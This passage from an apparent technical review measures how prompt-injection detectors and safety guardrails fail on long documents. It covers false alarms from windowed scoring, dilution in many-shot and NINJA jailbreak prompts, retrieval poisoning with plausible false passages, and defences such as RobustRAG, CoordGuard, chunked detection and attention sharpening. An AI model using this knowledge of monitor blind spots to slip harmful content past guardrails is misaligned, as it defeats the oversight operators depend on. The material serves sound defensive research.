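Real windows are not independent, so *p* and *N* alone do not determine the per-document rate. As *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), an online statistics notebook, explains, the chance of at least one false positive can be anywhere from *p* to *Np*. It equals *p* if a false positive in one window always comes with false positives in all the others, and *Np* if no document ever has more than one. False positives tend to occur together in neighbouring windows, so the true rate is usually below the formula's.

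The DeFuse figures show the effect of shared text. A 20-word document has two windows with ten words in common. Since 6.4% of these documents had at least one flagged window, the per-window rate was at least 3.2%, but the longer documents fit a rate of about 2%. This is probably because a suspicious phrase sets off several overlapping windows, so there are fewer separate alarms than flagged windows. False alarms still rise with length because windows far apart share no words. A long document therefore behaves like a smaller number of independent windows, and that number grows in proportion to its length.

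Geneticists have the same problem when they search a genome for links to disease. Xu, Tachmazidou and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, used windows that overlapped by half and replaced *N* in the Šidák correction with an effective number of independent tests. With one statistical test, roughly 1.16 million windows counted as about 616,000 independent tests. With the other two, the estimates exceeded the number of windows. Correlation cannot cause that, so their extrapolation from one chromosome to the whole genome must be rough. An operator also cannot work out the effective number from the overlap alone, because the differences between tests show that it depends on the classifier too.

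Differences between documents can cause much larger errors in the formula's predictions. Suppose 1% of an operator's documents are security manuals, and the classifier flags 10% of the windows in these but none in any other document. The average per-window rate is then 0.1%, and the formula predicts that 86% of million-token documents will be flagged. The true figure is 1%, because every alarm is in a manual. For a given average rate, variation between documents can only lower the share of documents flagged. It also concentrates the false alarms on the same users, in this case those who submit manuals.

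*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) found this concentration of false alarms when it tested injection detectors on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them, and still 12.3% after the researchers raised its threshold. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

The formula can also predict too few false alarms if the operator measures *p* on one kind of text and applies it to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the output of tools that AI agents use, such as a message confirming a password change, and false positive rates on ordinary text did not predict the rates on this output. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of benign tool outputs in one set of agent tasks and 66.9% in another.

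False alarms accumulate over an agent's task as they do over a document. ProtectAI v2 falsely flagged 30.1% of outputs. If any flagged output stops the task, it would stop 69.1% of the tasks, about what the formula gives for three independent outputs. PIGuard, another detector, flagged nearly as many outputs (29.5%) but would stop fewer tasks (59.8%). Its alarms may have been concentrated in fewer tasks, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

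### False alarms in the guardrail test

Chen and colleagues measured false alarms for six guardrails that read documents in separate windows. A document counted as flagged if any of its windows was flagged. The table shows the average share of safe documents that the guardrails flagged, with the number of windows in brackets.

| Document length (words) | 64-word windows | 128-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
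|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.78% (4) | 17.77% (2) | 14.22% (1) | 14.22% (1) |
| 1,024 | 30.78% (16) | 24.94% (8) | 20.76% (4) | 16.61% (2) |
| 4,096 | 44.27% (64) | 35.15% (32) | 27.79% (16) | 22.15% (8) |
| 16,384 | 64.20% (256) | 48.88% (128) | 39.08% (64) | 29.72% (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.45% (512) | 57.72% (256) | 45.40% (128) | 34.93% (64) |

The false alarm rate depends more on the number of windows than on the number of words. With 64 windows, the rate is 44% for documents of 4,096 words and 35% for documents of 32,768 words. Using smaller windows on the same 32,768-word documents raises the rate to 75%. Larger windows cause fewer false alarms but allow more dilution.

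These rates grow much more slowly than the independent formula predicts. With 64-word windows, a rate of 21.78% over four windows implies a per-window rate of 6.0%. At that rate, 16 windows would flag 63% of safe documents and 64 windows would flag 98%, but the measured rates are 31% and 44%. The 75.45% measured with 512 windows would imply a per-window rate of only 0.27%.

Part of the gap comes from the needles. Every safe document in this test, whatever its length, contains one needle, a passage labelled safe in a safety benchmark. Some of these benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, consist largely of harmless questions meant to provoke false alarms. The needles therefore cause many false alarms in short documents but add no new ones as the filler grows.

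To allow for this, suppose the needle sets off an alarm in 21% of documents and each filler window has a 0.23% chance of setting one off. The formula then matches the measurements at four and 512 windows. But it gives 24% for 16 windows and 32% for 64, both well below the measured rates, so the needle can't be the whole explanation.

The figures are also averages over six guardrails that differ a lot. On 256-word documents read whole, their false positive rates ranged from 8% to 33%. Averaging changes the shape of the curve, because a guardrail that already flags nearly every document cannot raise the average much further, and any more growth has to come from the others. For example, if one guardrail wrongly flags 1% of filler windows and another flags 0.01%, then with 512 windows the first flags 99% of documents and the second 5%, an average of 52%. If both had the mean per-window rate of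 about 0.5%, each would flag 92%. Differences between documents have the same effect.

Ordinary documents may cause more false alarms than the table suggests, because Chen and colleagues had screened the filler with guardrails from the same list of models as the six in this test, and nobody screens an ordinary report or code repository this way. Many of the alarms that remain despite this screening must come from windows that cut the screened passages in new places or join parts of two. However, most ordinary documents contain nothing as provocative as an XSTest question, so short ones may cause fewer alarms than the short documents here.

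### When harmful documents are rare

How much a false positive rate matters depends on how many of the documents are harmful. If a share π of documents is harmful, the classifier's recall is *R* and its per-document false positive rate is *F*, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose one document in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches every harmful document. Out of a million documents, it correctly flags 100. If its false positive rate per document is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign documents, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only about 1%. The table gives the precision at other false positive rates. The last column gives the highest false positive rate per window that would achieve each per-document rate, if every document has 1,954 independent windows.

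| Benign documents flagged | False alarms per million documents | Correct flags | Wrongly flagged windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | about 858,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 1 in 194,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 1.95 million |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 1 in 19.5 million |

In the first row, a flagged document is barely more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Even in the last row, half of the flagged documents are harmless.

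Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that researchers should judge injection detectors at very low false positive rates because most traffic is benign. On their benchmark of chatbot requests and application prompts, Meta's original Prompt Guard, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign inputs. They doubt that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use.

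They also compared detectors by the share of injections each caught at fixed false positive rates. PromptShield is their own detector, and the number after its name is its parameter count.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
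| PromptShield, 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

AUROC does not predict these results well. Prompt Guard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer injections at three of the four false positive rates. The smaller PromptShield model has an AUROC of 0.976, yet no usable threshold brought its false positive rate down to 0.05%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and most thresholds flag far too many benign inputs to be usable.

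The figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data.

Even the lowest of these rates is too high for very long documents. Over 1,954 independent windows, a per-window rate of 0.05% would flag 62% of benign documents. Flagging only 1% would require a per-window rate about a hundred times lower than the lowest in the table. The benchmark's test set has about 24,000 items, too few to measure such a rate.

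### What a higher threshold misses

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses harmful windows that score below it. When Jacob and colleagues raised Prompt Guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988, its false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 1.0%, and the share of injections it caught fell from 22.8% to 12.8%.

The loss in detection depends on how much a harmful passage raises a window's score. Suppose benign window scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the operator sets the threshold for each length so that 1% of benign documents exceed it. A harmful passage raises the score of one window. The table shows how often that window's score exceeds the threshold.

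| Windows | Threshold above the benign average | Score raised by 3σ | By 4σ | By 6σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33σ | 75% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 3.29σ | 39% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 196 | 3.88σ | 19% | 55% | 98% |
| 1,954 | 4.41σ | 8% | 34% | 94% |

The threshold rises slowly with length, so a blatant passage remains detectable in a very long document, but a faint one does not. Short passages are often faint because they fill only a small part of their window. Real benign scores are more erratic, so the threshold would have to rise further than it does in the table.

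If the operator uses the threshold for the longest documents at all lengths, the monitor also misses more passages in short documents. With that 4.41σ threshold, it would catch 8% of the 3σ passages in one-window documents, compared with 75% using a threshold set for that length. Using a threshold set for short documents on long ones causes false alarms. The Gemini probe that flagged 82% of long benign prompts used a threshold that its developers had chosen on short ones.

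Whether false alarms rise or fall with document length depends on the aggregation rule. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, some of which average a score over all tokens. Averages are noisier in short texts, so a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at one length gives about 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it, provided the average score of human text stays the same. Replacing the maximum with the mean may therefore move false alarms from long documents to short ones. The average of another score changed with length, and a threshold set on long text produced few false alarms on short text but missed more AI-written passages.

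In tests on long documents, some detectors raise false alarms and others miss injections. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine injection detectors on research papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, with and without an injection. Prompt Guard 2 caught every injected paper but flagged 75% of the clean ones. PIShield flagged no clean documents but missed 34% of the injected papers and 85% of the injected emails. A detector based on the DeBERTa encoder flagged nothing.

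Raising the threshold misses few harmful passages if they score far above everything benign. At its default threshold, DeFuse flagged every benign 2,000-word document. With the threshold raised above all of those documents' scores, it still caught 96.8% of the 2,000-word documents that contained an injection. But the same software had generated these injections and the ones in DeFuse's training data. Szczepaniak and colleagues also built injections from wording absent from DeFuse's training data and placed them in 100-word documents. With the threshold set to give no false positives, DeFuse caught an average of only 35% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

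## What do studies of long-context jailbreaks and poisoned retrieval show?

A long or hostile prompt can make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, and it can also make a monitor less likely to notice. Most studies measure only one of these effects. A high success rate against an unmonitored model does not show how well a monitor works, and a missed attack does no harm if the model refuses it anyway. When an operator relies on both,

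share of attacks that succeed = (share the model complies with) × (share of those that the monitor misses)

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured both factors in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight language models harmful requests from the public HarmBench set, with and without a web page on the same subject. GPT-4o rated how harmful each response was, and the guardrail LlamaGuard3 then checked the responses. The share that the guardrail missed is the number of harmful responses left after its check divided by the number before it.

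| | Harmful responses | Harmful responses after filtering | Share missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 24.6% | 3.6% | 15% | 7–9% |
| Request with a web page | 46.4% | 5.1% | 11% | 21–25% |

The web page nearly doubled the share of harmful responses, but the guardrail missed a slightly smaller fraction of them. The rise from 3.6% to 5.1% therefore comes from the models' behaviour, not from worse detection. However, the guardrail's false positive rate roughly tripled.

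Combining figures from separate studies is riskier. Suppose an attack works on a model half the time, and a monitor flags 65% of the attack prompts. If success and detection are independent, 17.5% of the attacks work without being flagged. But the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor catches every prompt that works, to 35%, if every prompt it misses works.

### Guardrails on long jailbreak prompts

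Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that long prompts full of examples of harmful behaviour could override the safety training of models at the time. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the NINJA method, found that long harmless context also makes models more likely to comply with a harmful request.

Both findings are about models, but Anthropic also tested a defence that classified and modified prompts before the model received them. In one case, it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. That drop combines the effects of detecting the attack and changing the prompt, so it does not measure how many attacks the classifier recognised.

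Chen and colleagues tested guardrails on both kinds of prompt. Their many-shot set has 320 prompts averaging 26,278 words, and their NINJA set has 960 prompts averaging 4,558 words. Both sets reuse the same 80 harmful requests, so they are less varied than their sizes suggest. The table shows the percentage of prompts each guardrail flagged. In the "windows" columns, the guardrail first read the whole prompt, and the software could split the prompt into windows only if the guardrail had not flagged it.

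| Guardrail | Many-shot, whole | Many-shot, windows | NINJA, whole | NINJA, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 75.00 | 100.00 | 60.31 | 99.27 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 75.62 | 100.00 | 35.21 | 67.71 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 80.62 | 100.00 | 53.54 | 70.00 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 99.69 | 100.00 | 75.73 | 75.73 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.50 | 96.35 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.62 | 100.00 | 72.71 | 78.44 |
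| Mean | 73.59 | 100.00 | 65.00 | 81.25 |

YuFeng-XGuard's 10.62% is misleading because it labelled only four of the 320 prompts safe. It flagged 34, and its output for the other 282 (88.1%) contained no readable verdict, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples in the prompt. A guardrail of this kind is itself a language model, so text that steers the monitored model can steer the guardrail too. Software that also blocked prompts without a verdict would have stopped 316 of the 320, raising the mean for the six guardrails to 88%.

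Mean recall on the many-shot set fell from 93.3% at 4,000 words to 39.4% at a nominal 64,000 (the longest prompt has 58,004 words). The loss was very uneven across models. Qwen3Guard flagged every prompt in the set and PolyGuard missed one, so the other four models must have flagged only about a tenth of the longest prompts on average.

Dilution by benign text is an unlikely cause because harmful examples fill these prompts at every length. Recall fell only a third as much when Chen and colleagues repeated a harmful needle throughout a document. But the many-shot prompts are longer and, unlike a repeated needle, can disrupt the guardrail's output.

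The recurring examples also explain why windows work so well on this set. Almost every window contains harmful text, so the guardrail gets many chances to flag the prompt. The average prompt fills about 50 windows of 512 words. Even if the guardrail had only a 10% chance of flagging each window, independently of the others, it would flag the prompt with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

A NINJA prompt has one harmful request in otherwise harmless text, so the request appears in only one or two windows. Windowing still helps by reducing dilution, but the guardrail has to detect the request within a window. Even with windowing, the two NemotronGuard models missed about three in ten of these prompts. PolyGuard's result did not change, presumably because the settings Chen and colleagues chose for it on their needle test left prompts of this length whole.

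Both sets contain only attacks, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms. A program that flagged every input would score 100% on each. On the needle test, which does include safe documents, reading them in windows caused many false alarms.

### When the prompt includes retrieved text

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The retriever usually cuts the documents into pieces called chunks first, and these determine which text the model receives. Chunks are different from a monitor's windows, which determine which text the classifier scores together.

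The retriever's chunk boundaries need not match the monitor's window boundaries. Suppose a retriever returns five chunks of 512 tokens and the software joins them end to end. With SusFactor's settings, a monitor needs six windows to cover the result, and four of them contain the end of one chunk and the start of the next. Those two chunks may come from unrelated documents. An operator can avoid mixing them in one window by scoring each chunk separately before joining them.

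Changing a retriever's chunks therefore tests something different from changing a monitor's windows. Nawal and colleagues split each web page into 512-token chunks with a 50-token overlap, and gave six models only the five chunks that best matched the harmful request. On a scale from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the mean harmfulness of the responses barely changed, from 2.66 with the page to 2.62 with the chunks, compared with 1.74 without any page.

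Selecting chunks by relevance probably keeps the text that matters most. In the main experiment, with eight models, pages on unrelated subjects did not raise harmfulness above the level without a page. Pages on the same subject raised the mean from 1.80 to 2.25, even when they argued against the harmful behaviour. The selection may also have removed little text. Five adjoining chunks cover 2,360 tokens, so any shorter page would have reached the model complete.

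A page that warns against a crime is harmless on its own, so a classifier that reads only that page should pass it. LlamaGuard3 flagged 18.8% of the pages that most strongly opposed the requested behaviour and 39.4% of those that most directly enabled it. Screening pages before the model reads them would therefore leave most of this effect in place.

Nawal and colleagues also gave LlamaGuard3 the request and the page together, using 577 pairs from the two extremes.

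| Request paired with the page | Request alone flagged | Page alone flagged | Both together flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral request to summarise the page | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Harmless trivia question, with its own page | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Combining the texts lowered detection by about 11 points in each of the first two rows. The page weakened the signal from harmful requests, and the neutral request weakened the signal from suspicious pages. These results support scoring the request and the page separately and flagging the pair if either is flagged. That rule would catch at least 97.1% of the pairs with a harmful request and 45.6% of those with a neutral one. It would flag only 0.4% of the trivia pairs, although trivia is an easy test of false alarms.

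*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness with harmless Wikipedia text. The study ran five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, first without and then with five retrieved passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the guardrails judged a model's response instead of the request, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts.

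On 1,569 harmless requests chosen to provoke false alarms, most changes went the other way, from a false alarm to a correct verdict. Benign text seems to make guardrails more likely to answer "safe" whether or not that is correct, as it did for most guardrails in the needle test.

A single retrieved passage caused most of the changes in the guardrails' verdicts, and adding up to ten had little further effect. She et al. conclude that length is probably not the main cause. This is consistent with the large losses Chen et al. measured, because most of those came at lengths well beyond a handful of passages. Telling the guardrails to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails it raised the share of changes that were for the worse.

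Training on long inputs may help more. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from the software company ServiceNow, which they trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 long items, including RAG prompts, conversations and incident reports. They started with benign text and inserted harmful statements or prompt injections at varying depths in some of it. The guardrail can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

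| What the guardrail looked for | Recall, direct | False positives, direct | Recall, with reasoning | False positives, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 96% | 1% | 78% | 0% |
| Attacks on the model | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |

These results are far better than those of most guardrails in the needle test at similar lengths. But the researchers wrote both the training data and the test, and they ran no other guardrail on it, so the items may have been easier to classify. They also don't report results by length or document type, and more than half the items had between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 18-point drop in recall with reasoning is more informative, because it was measured with the same model on the same items.

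They did compare guardrails on another in-house test, of 4,326 records of AI agents at work, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They ran Prompt Guard 2 on overlapping windows of each record and kept the highest score. It flagged 75% of the records that contained attacks and 71% of those that did not, so it barely distinguished the two. AprielGuard, answering directly, flagged 91% and 1% respectively. On public benchmarks, Prompt Guard 2 had similar recall, 77%, but a false positive rate of only 17%. The higher rate on agent records is consistent with keeping the highest score across more windows, although these records also differ from ordinary prompts in content.

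### False passages that look harmless

An attacker can also corrupt a RAG system without writing anything that a harm classifier should flag. The standard example is PoisonedRAG, an attack by Wei Zou and colleagues that places false passages in the collection a retriever searches. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of attack with a system that says Mount Fuji is the highest mountain.

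A passage that makes this claim contains no threat, dangerous information or instruction to the model, and it can be polite and well written. A classifier that has learned to recognise such content should give it the same low score as a passage about Mount Everest, since the two differ only in whether they are true. Smaller windows or a better aggregation rule would not help, because no window would score high. An injected instruction in a retrieved passage does have a recognisable form, which an injection detector can learn.

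If the other retrieved passages give a different answer, they may contain the evidence that something is wrong, but a monitor that scores passages separately cannot use it.

### Separate answers for separate passages

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, divides the *k* retrieved passages into ⌈*k*/ω⌉ groups of up to ω passages and has the model answer the question separately from each group. A false passage can therefore influence only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers so that a few corrupted ones cannot determine the result.

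In one version, the software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest, without seeing the passages again. Suppose the model answers separately from each of ten passages. Seven answers name Everest, one names Fuji and two name no mountain. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, only Everest remains. Repeating "Fuji" within one answer does not help the attacker, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

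The other version combines the groups each time the model chooses the next token. Each group produces a probability for every possible token, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a corrupted group can add at most 1 to any token's total, however persuasive its passage is.

Because of these limits, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that the answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in a given number of passages. On one set of questions about current events, they could prove this for 38% of the questions. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the set correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

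Unlike a monitor that uses the maximum score, RobustRAG combines answers so that one false passage is not enough to change the result. However, it does not warn the operator of an attack. Because the model answers from each group of passages separately, RobustRAG may also fail on questions that require facts from several passages, just as a monitor that scores windows separately fails when the evidence is spread across a document.

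The main limit of the defense by Xiang and colleagues is that useful benign passages have to outnumber malicious ones. They mostly tested one malicious passage among ten, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results from a trusted search engine.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested a harder case, in which three false passages support the same answer and the prompt includes only five retrieved passages. At least one false passage was retrieved for 94.1% of the targeted questions, and all three for 52.9%. When all three are retrieved, they are a majority of the passages the model reads, even if they are a negligible part of a large collection.

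In this test, RobustRAG and a related method, ReliabilityRAG, barely helped. When at least one false passage was retrieved, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% without a defence. The rate was 22.8% with one false passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Even when only two of the five passages are false, the other three do not always contain the answer. The result does not contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, which covers only certain questions and a limited number of malicious passages.

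### Detecting false passages by comparing them

Other methods compare passages to find the false ones and remove or flag them. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that checks each pair of passages for contradictions and measures how far each passage's meaning lies from the group's average. It also checks each passage for suspicious wording and internal contradictions. It scores the group by averaging the passages' estimated probabilities of being poisoned, weighted by their relevance to the question. This averaging can dilute one passage's high score. If five passages are equally relevant and one scores 0.95 while the others score 0.02, the group scores only 0.21.

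Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, group passages by similarity, filter out those structured like known attacks, and have a language model check whether the rest are consistent. When an attacker reworded passages to evade the structural filter, adding the consistency check cut the attack's success rate from 32.0% to 15.0%. It also raised accuracy by 18 points when there was no attack. But the defence adds 16 to 19 seconds to each question, which is too slow for most chat applications.

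Looking for the odd one out fails when the false passages are in the majority, because then an honest passage is the outlier. Li and colleagues therefore look for suspicious agreement. Their method, CoordGuard, converts the question and each passage into vectors and measures how similar they are. For each pair of passages *i* and *j*, it computes

*W*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ × min(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two passages and *r*ᵢ is the similarity between passage *i* and the question. A pair scores highly only if the passages resemble each other and both are close to the question. If *S* is 0.9 and both passages have a relevance of 0.8, the pair scores 0.72. If one passage's relevance is only 0.3, the pair scores 0.27.

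CoordGuard then links the pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question into groups of connected passages. It ranks the groups by the similarity, relevance and number of their passages. It can remove the top group every time, or only when the group's score exceeds a threshold set on harmless questions. The method requires neither examples of poisoned passages nor the right answer.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
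|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard with a threshold | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, always removing the top group | 16.7% | 19.2% |

With a threshold, CoordGuard prevents a good part of the successful attacks with little loss of accuracy. Removing the top group every time prevents far more but loses more than a third of the correct answers. To check that the benefit did not come simply from giving the model less text, Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages at random, and the attack still succeeded 48% of the time.

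CoordGuard can remove honest passages because those about the same fact also resemble each other. When it always removes the top group, it removes passages for about 90% of harmless questions. Its score is also a weak indicator of an attack, with an AUROC between 0.657 and 0.740 depending on the model that produces the vectors. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the false passages against the complete defence.

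## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Each repair researchers have tested addresses one or two of these failures, and some make another worse. For example, splitting a document into windows lets guardrails catch most of the harmful passages they would otherwise miss in long text, but it also makes them flag many more harmless documents.

### Windows chosen by length

The best-measured repair for dilution is to check the document in separate windows and flag it if any window is flagged. Chen and colleagues call this chunked detection.

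The researchers compared settings by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful documents flagged, *FP* the number of benign documents flagged, and *FN* the number of harmful documents missed. The formula leaves out benign documents that the classifier passes. The table shows the average F1 of six guardrails as a percentage.

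| How the guardrails read the document | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| 64-word windows | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| 128-word windows | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| 256-word windows | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| 512-word windows | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

Scoring documents in windows nearly doubles F1 for the longest documents and lowers it by about a point for the shortest. At 32,768 words, the F1 scores of 64-word and 512-word windows differ by only 1.5 points, although the 64-word windows flagged more than twice as many benign documents. The F1 gap is small because 58% of the test documents are harmful, so benign documents can add relatively few false positives. At this length, 256-word windows have the highest F1, but an operator with mostly benign traffic would do better with 512-word windows, which cause fewer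 false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also let the setting vary with document length, which they call routing. For each guardrail, they made a table with 16 entries, one for each combination of eight document lengths and two kinds of text (prompts and responses). Each entry holds the setting that gave the highest F1 on 70% of the needles. That setting can be to leave the document whole.

1. The guardrail reads the whole document. If it answers "unsafe", the software flags the document and stops.
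2. Otherwise, the software looks up the document's length and kind in the routing table.
3. If the entry lists a window size, the guardrail reads the document again in windows of that size, and any unsafe window flags it.

On the remaining 30% of needles, F1 rose from 64.86% to 82.03%. Precision fell slightly, from 82.4% to 80.3%, so the gain came from recall, which must have risen from about 54% to about 84%. The false positive rate rose from 16.92% to 29.40%.

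In ordinary traffic, the same change could lower F1. If each setup kept its recall and false positive rate but only 1% of documents were harmful, F1 would be about 5.9% without windows and 5.4% with them. With windows, the monitor would flag about 40 more harmless documents for each additional harmful one it caught. That may be acceptable if a flag triggers a second check that takes little effort, but not if it blocks the user.

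Most of the benefit comes from using windows at all. The average score across five tests (F1, or recall on the two attack-only sets) was 61.8 with no repair, 82.2 with one fixed setting for all lengths, and 83.6 with the complete procedure. An operator without the data to fit a routing table therefore loses little by using one fixed setting.

At 256 words, the guardrails processed 1.44 times as many tokens as in a single reading, and at 32,768 words they processed 2.94 times as many. Step 1 accounts for one full reading. Each window also needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions, which probably explains much of the rest. The token count overstates the extra computation, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, and a short window has few. Skipping step 1 lowered the average score by only 0.1 points, and in mostly benign traffic it would save a full reading of nearly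 every document.

The benefit also depends on the guardrail. F1 on the main test rose from 53.8% to 82.8% for NemotronGuardV3 but only from 80.8% to 82.8% for PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well. PolyGuard's average across all five tests fell by 0.1 points. No window size helps when the harmful meaning depends on text in different windows.

### Sharpening attention

A guardrail can also read the document whole if the software counteracts dilution inside the model. Chen and colleagues did this by changing the attention heads that respond most to harmful passages. To find them, they measured how much more attention each head gave to a needle token than to a filler token, ranked the heads at each document length, and kept those that ranked highest across all lengths. Finding the heads requires labelled needles, but only once, before the guardrail is deployed.

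In the chosen heads, the software divides every attention logit by a temperature τ below 1. In the simplified model of attention from earlier, a harmful token's advantage *d* over a benign token becomes *d*/τ:

share = *n*·*e*^(*d*/τ) / (*n*·*e*^(*d*/τ) + *h*)

With τ = 0.5, a logit advantage of 2 becomes 4, so a 100-token harmful passage in a 32,768-token document gets about 14% of the head's attention instead of 2%. Lowering τ enlarges all differences between logits, so if a benign token has a higher logit than the harmful ones, that token gains attention instead.

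Of the 12 combinations of temperature and number of heads tested, a temperature of 0.5 in the top 10% of heads worked best at 512 words and above. At 32,768 words it raised F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%, well below the 78.1% achieved with the best windows. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads gave only 48.6%, and at 256 words it lowered F1 from 82.7% to 79.0%.

The next table compares the two repairs, each with its own routing table. It covers the main needle test and two sets of model responses, from Qwen3GuardTest and ReasoningShieldTest, which the researchers embedded in up to 16,384 words of Wikipedia text.

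| Test | Measure | Whole document | Windows | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main needle test | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| | False positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3GuardTest, lengthened | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| | False positive rate | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| ReasoningShieldTest, lengthened | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| | False positive rate | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

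Three of the false positive rates fell, even though step 1 of the procedure never withdraws a flag. The drop must come from replies without a readable verdict. The researchers count these as errors, and a second reading can replace them with a correct "safe". Part of the measured gain therefore comes from repairing garbled replies rather than from better detection. This probably matters most for the two NemotronGuard models, whose F1 on the lengthened sets was only 12% to 20% before the repairs.

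Both methods also helped with other kinds of filler. In real chatbot conversations, F1 rose from 47.0% to 71.0% with windows and to 59.0% with sharpening. In source code, where the guardrails already did better, F1 rose from 67.9% to 80.0% with windows and to 76.5% with sharpening.

Sharpening required 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading, because many documents were still read twice. Dividing the logits itself adds almost no computation. The main restriction is that an operator who uses a guardrail through another company's servers cannot alter its attention heads. Chen and colleagues recommend windows for those guardrails and wherever recall matters most, and sharpening where time or computation is limited.

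### Thresholds and reference examples for each length

When a monitor flags documents based on their highest window score, no single threshold suits all document lengths, so the operator can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Suppose the operator wants to flag a share α of benign documents.

1. Collect benign documents from the traffic the monitor will screen, including difficult ones such as security manuals, and have people check that they are harmless.
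2. Sort them into length bands. If the longest documents in a band are at most twice as long as the shortest, the false positive rate should vary no more than about twofold within it.
3. Run the complete monitor on every document, with the window length, stride and aggregation rule it will have in use, and record the document scores.
4. In a band with *n* documents, multiply α by *n* + 1 and round down to get *k*. Set the threshold at the *k*-th highest score, and flag later documents that score above it.
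5. Run harmful documents of the same lengths through the monitor to see how much recall remains.
6. Repeat the procedure when the classifier, the settings or the traffic changes.

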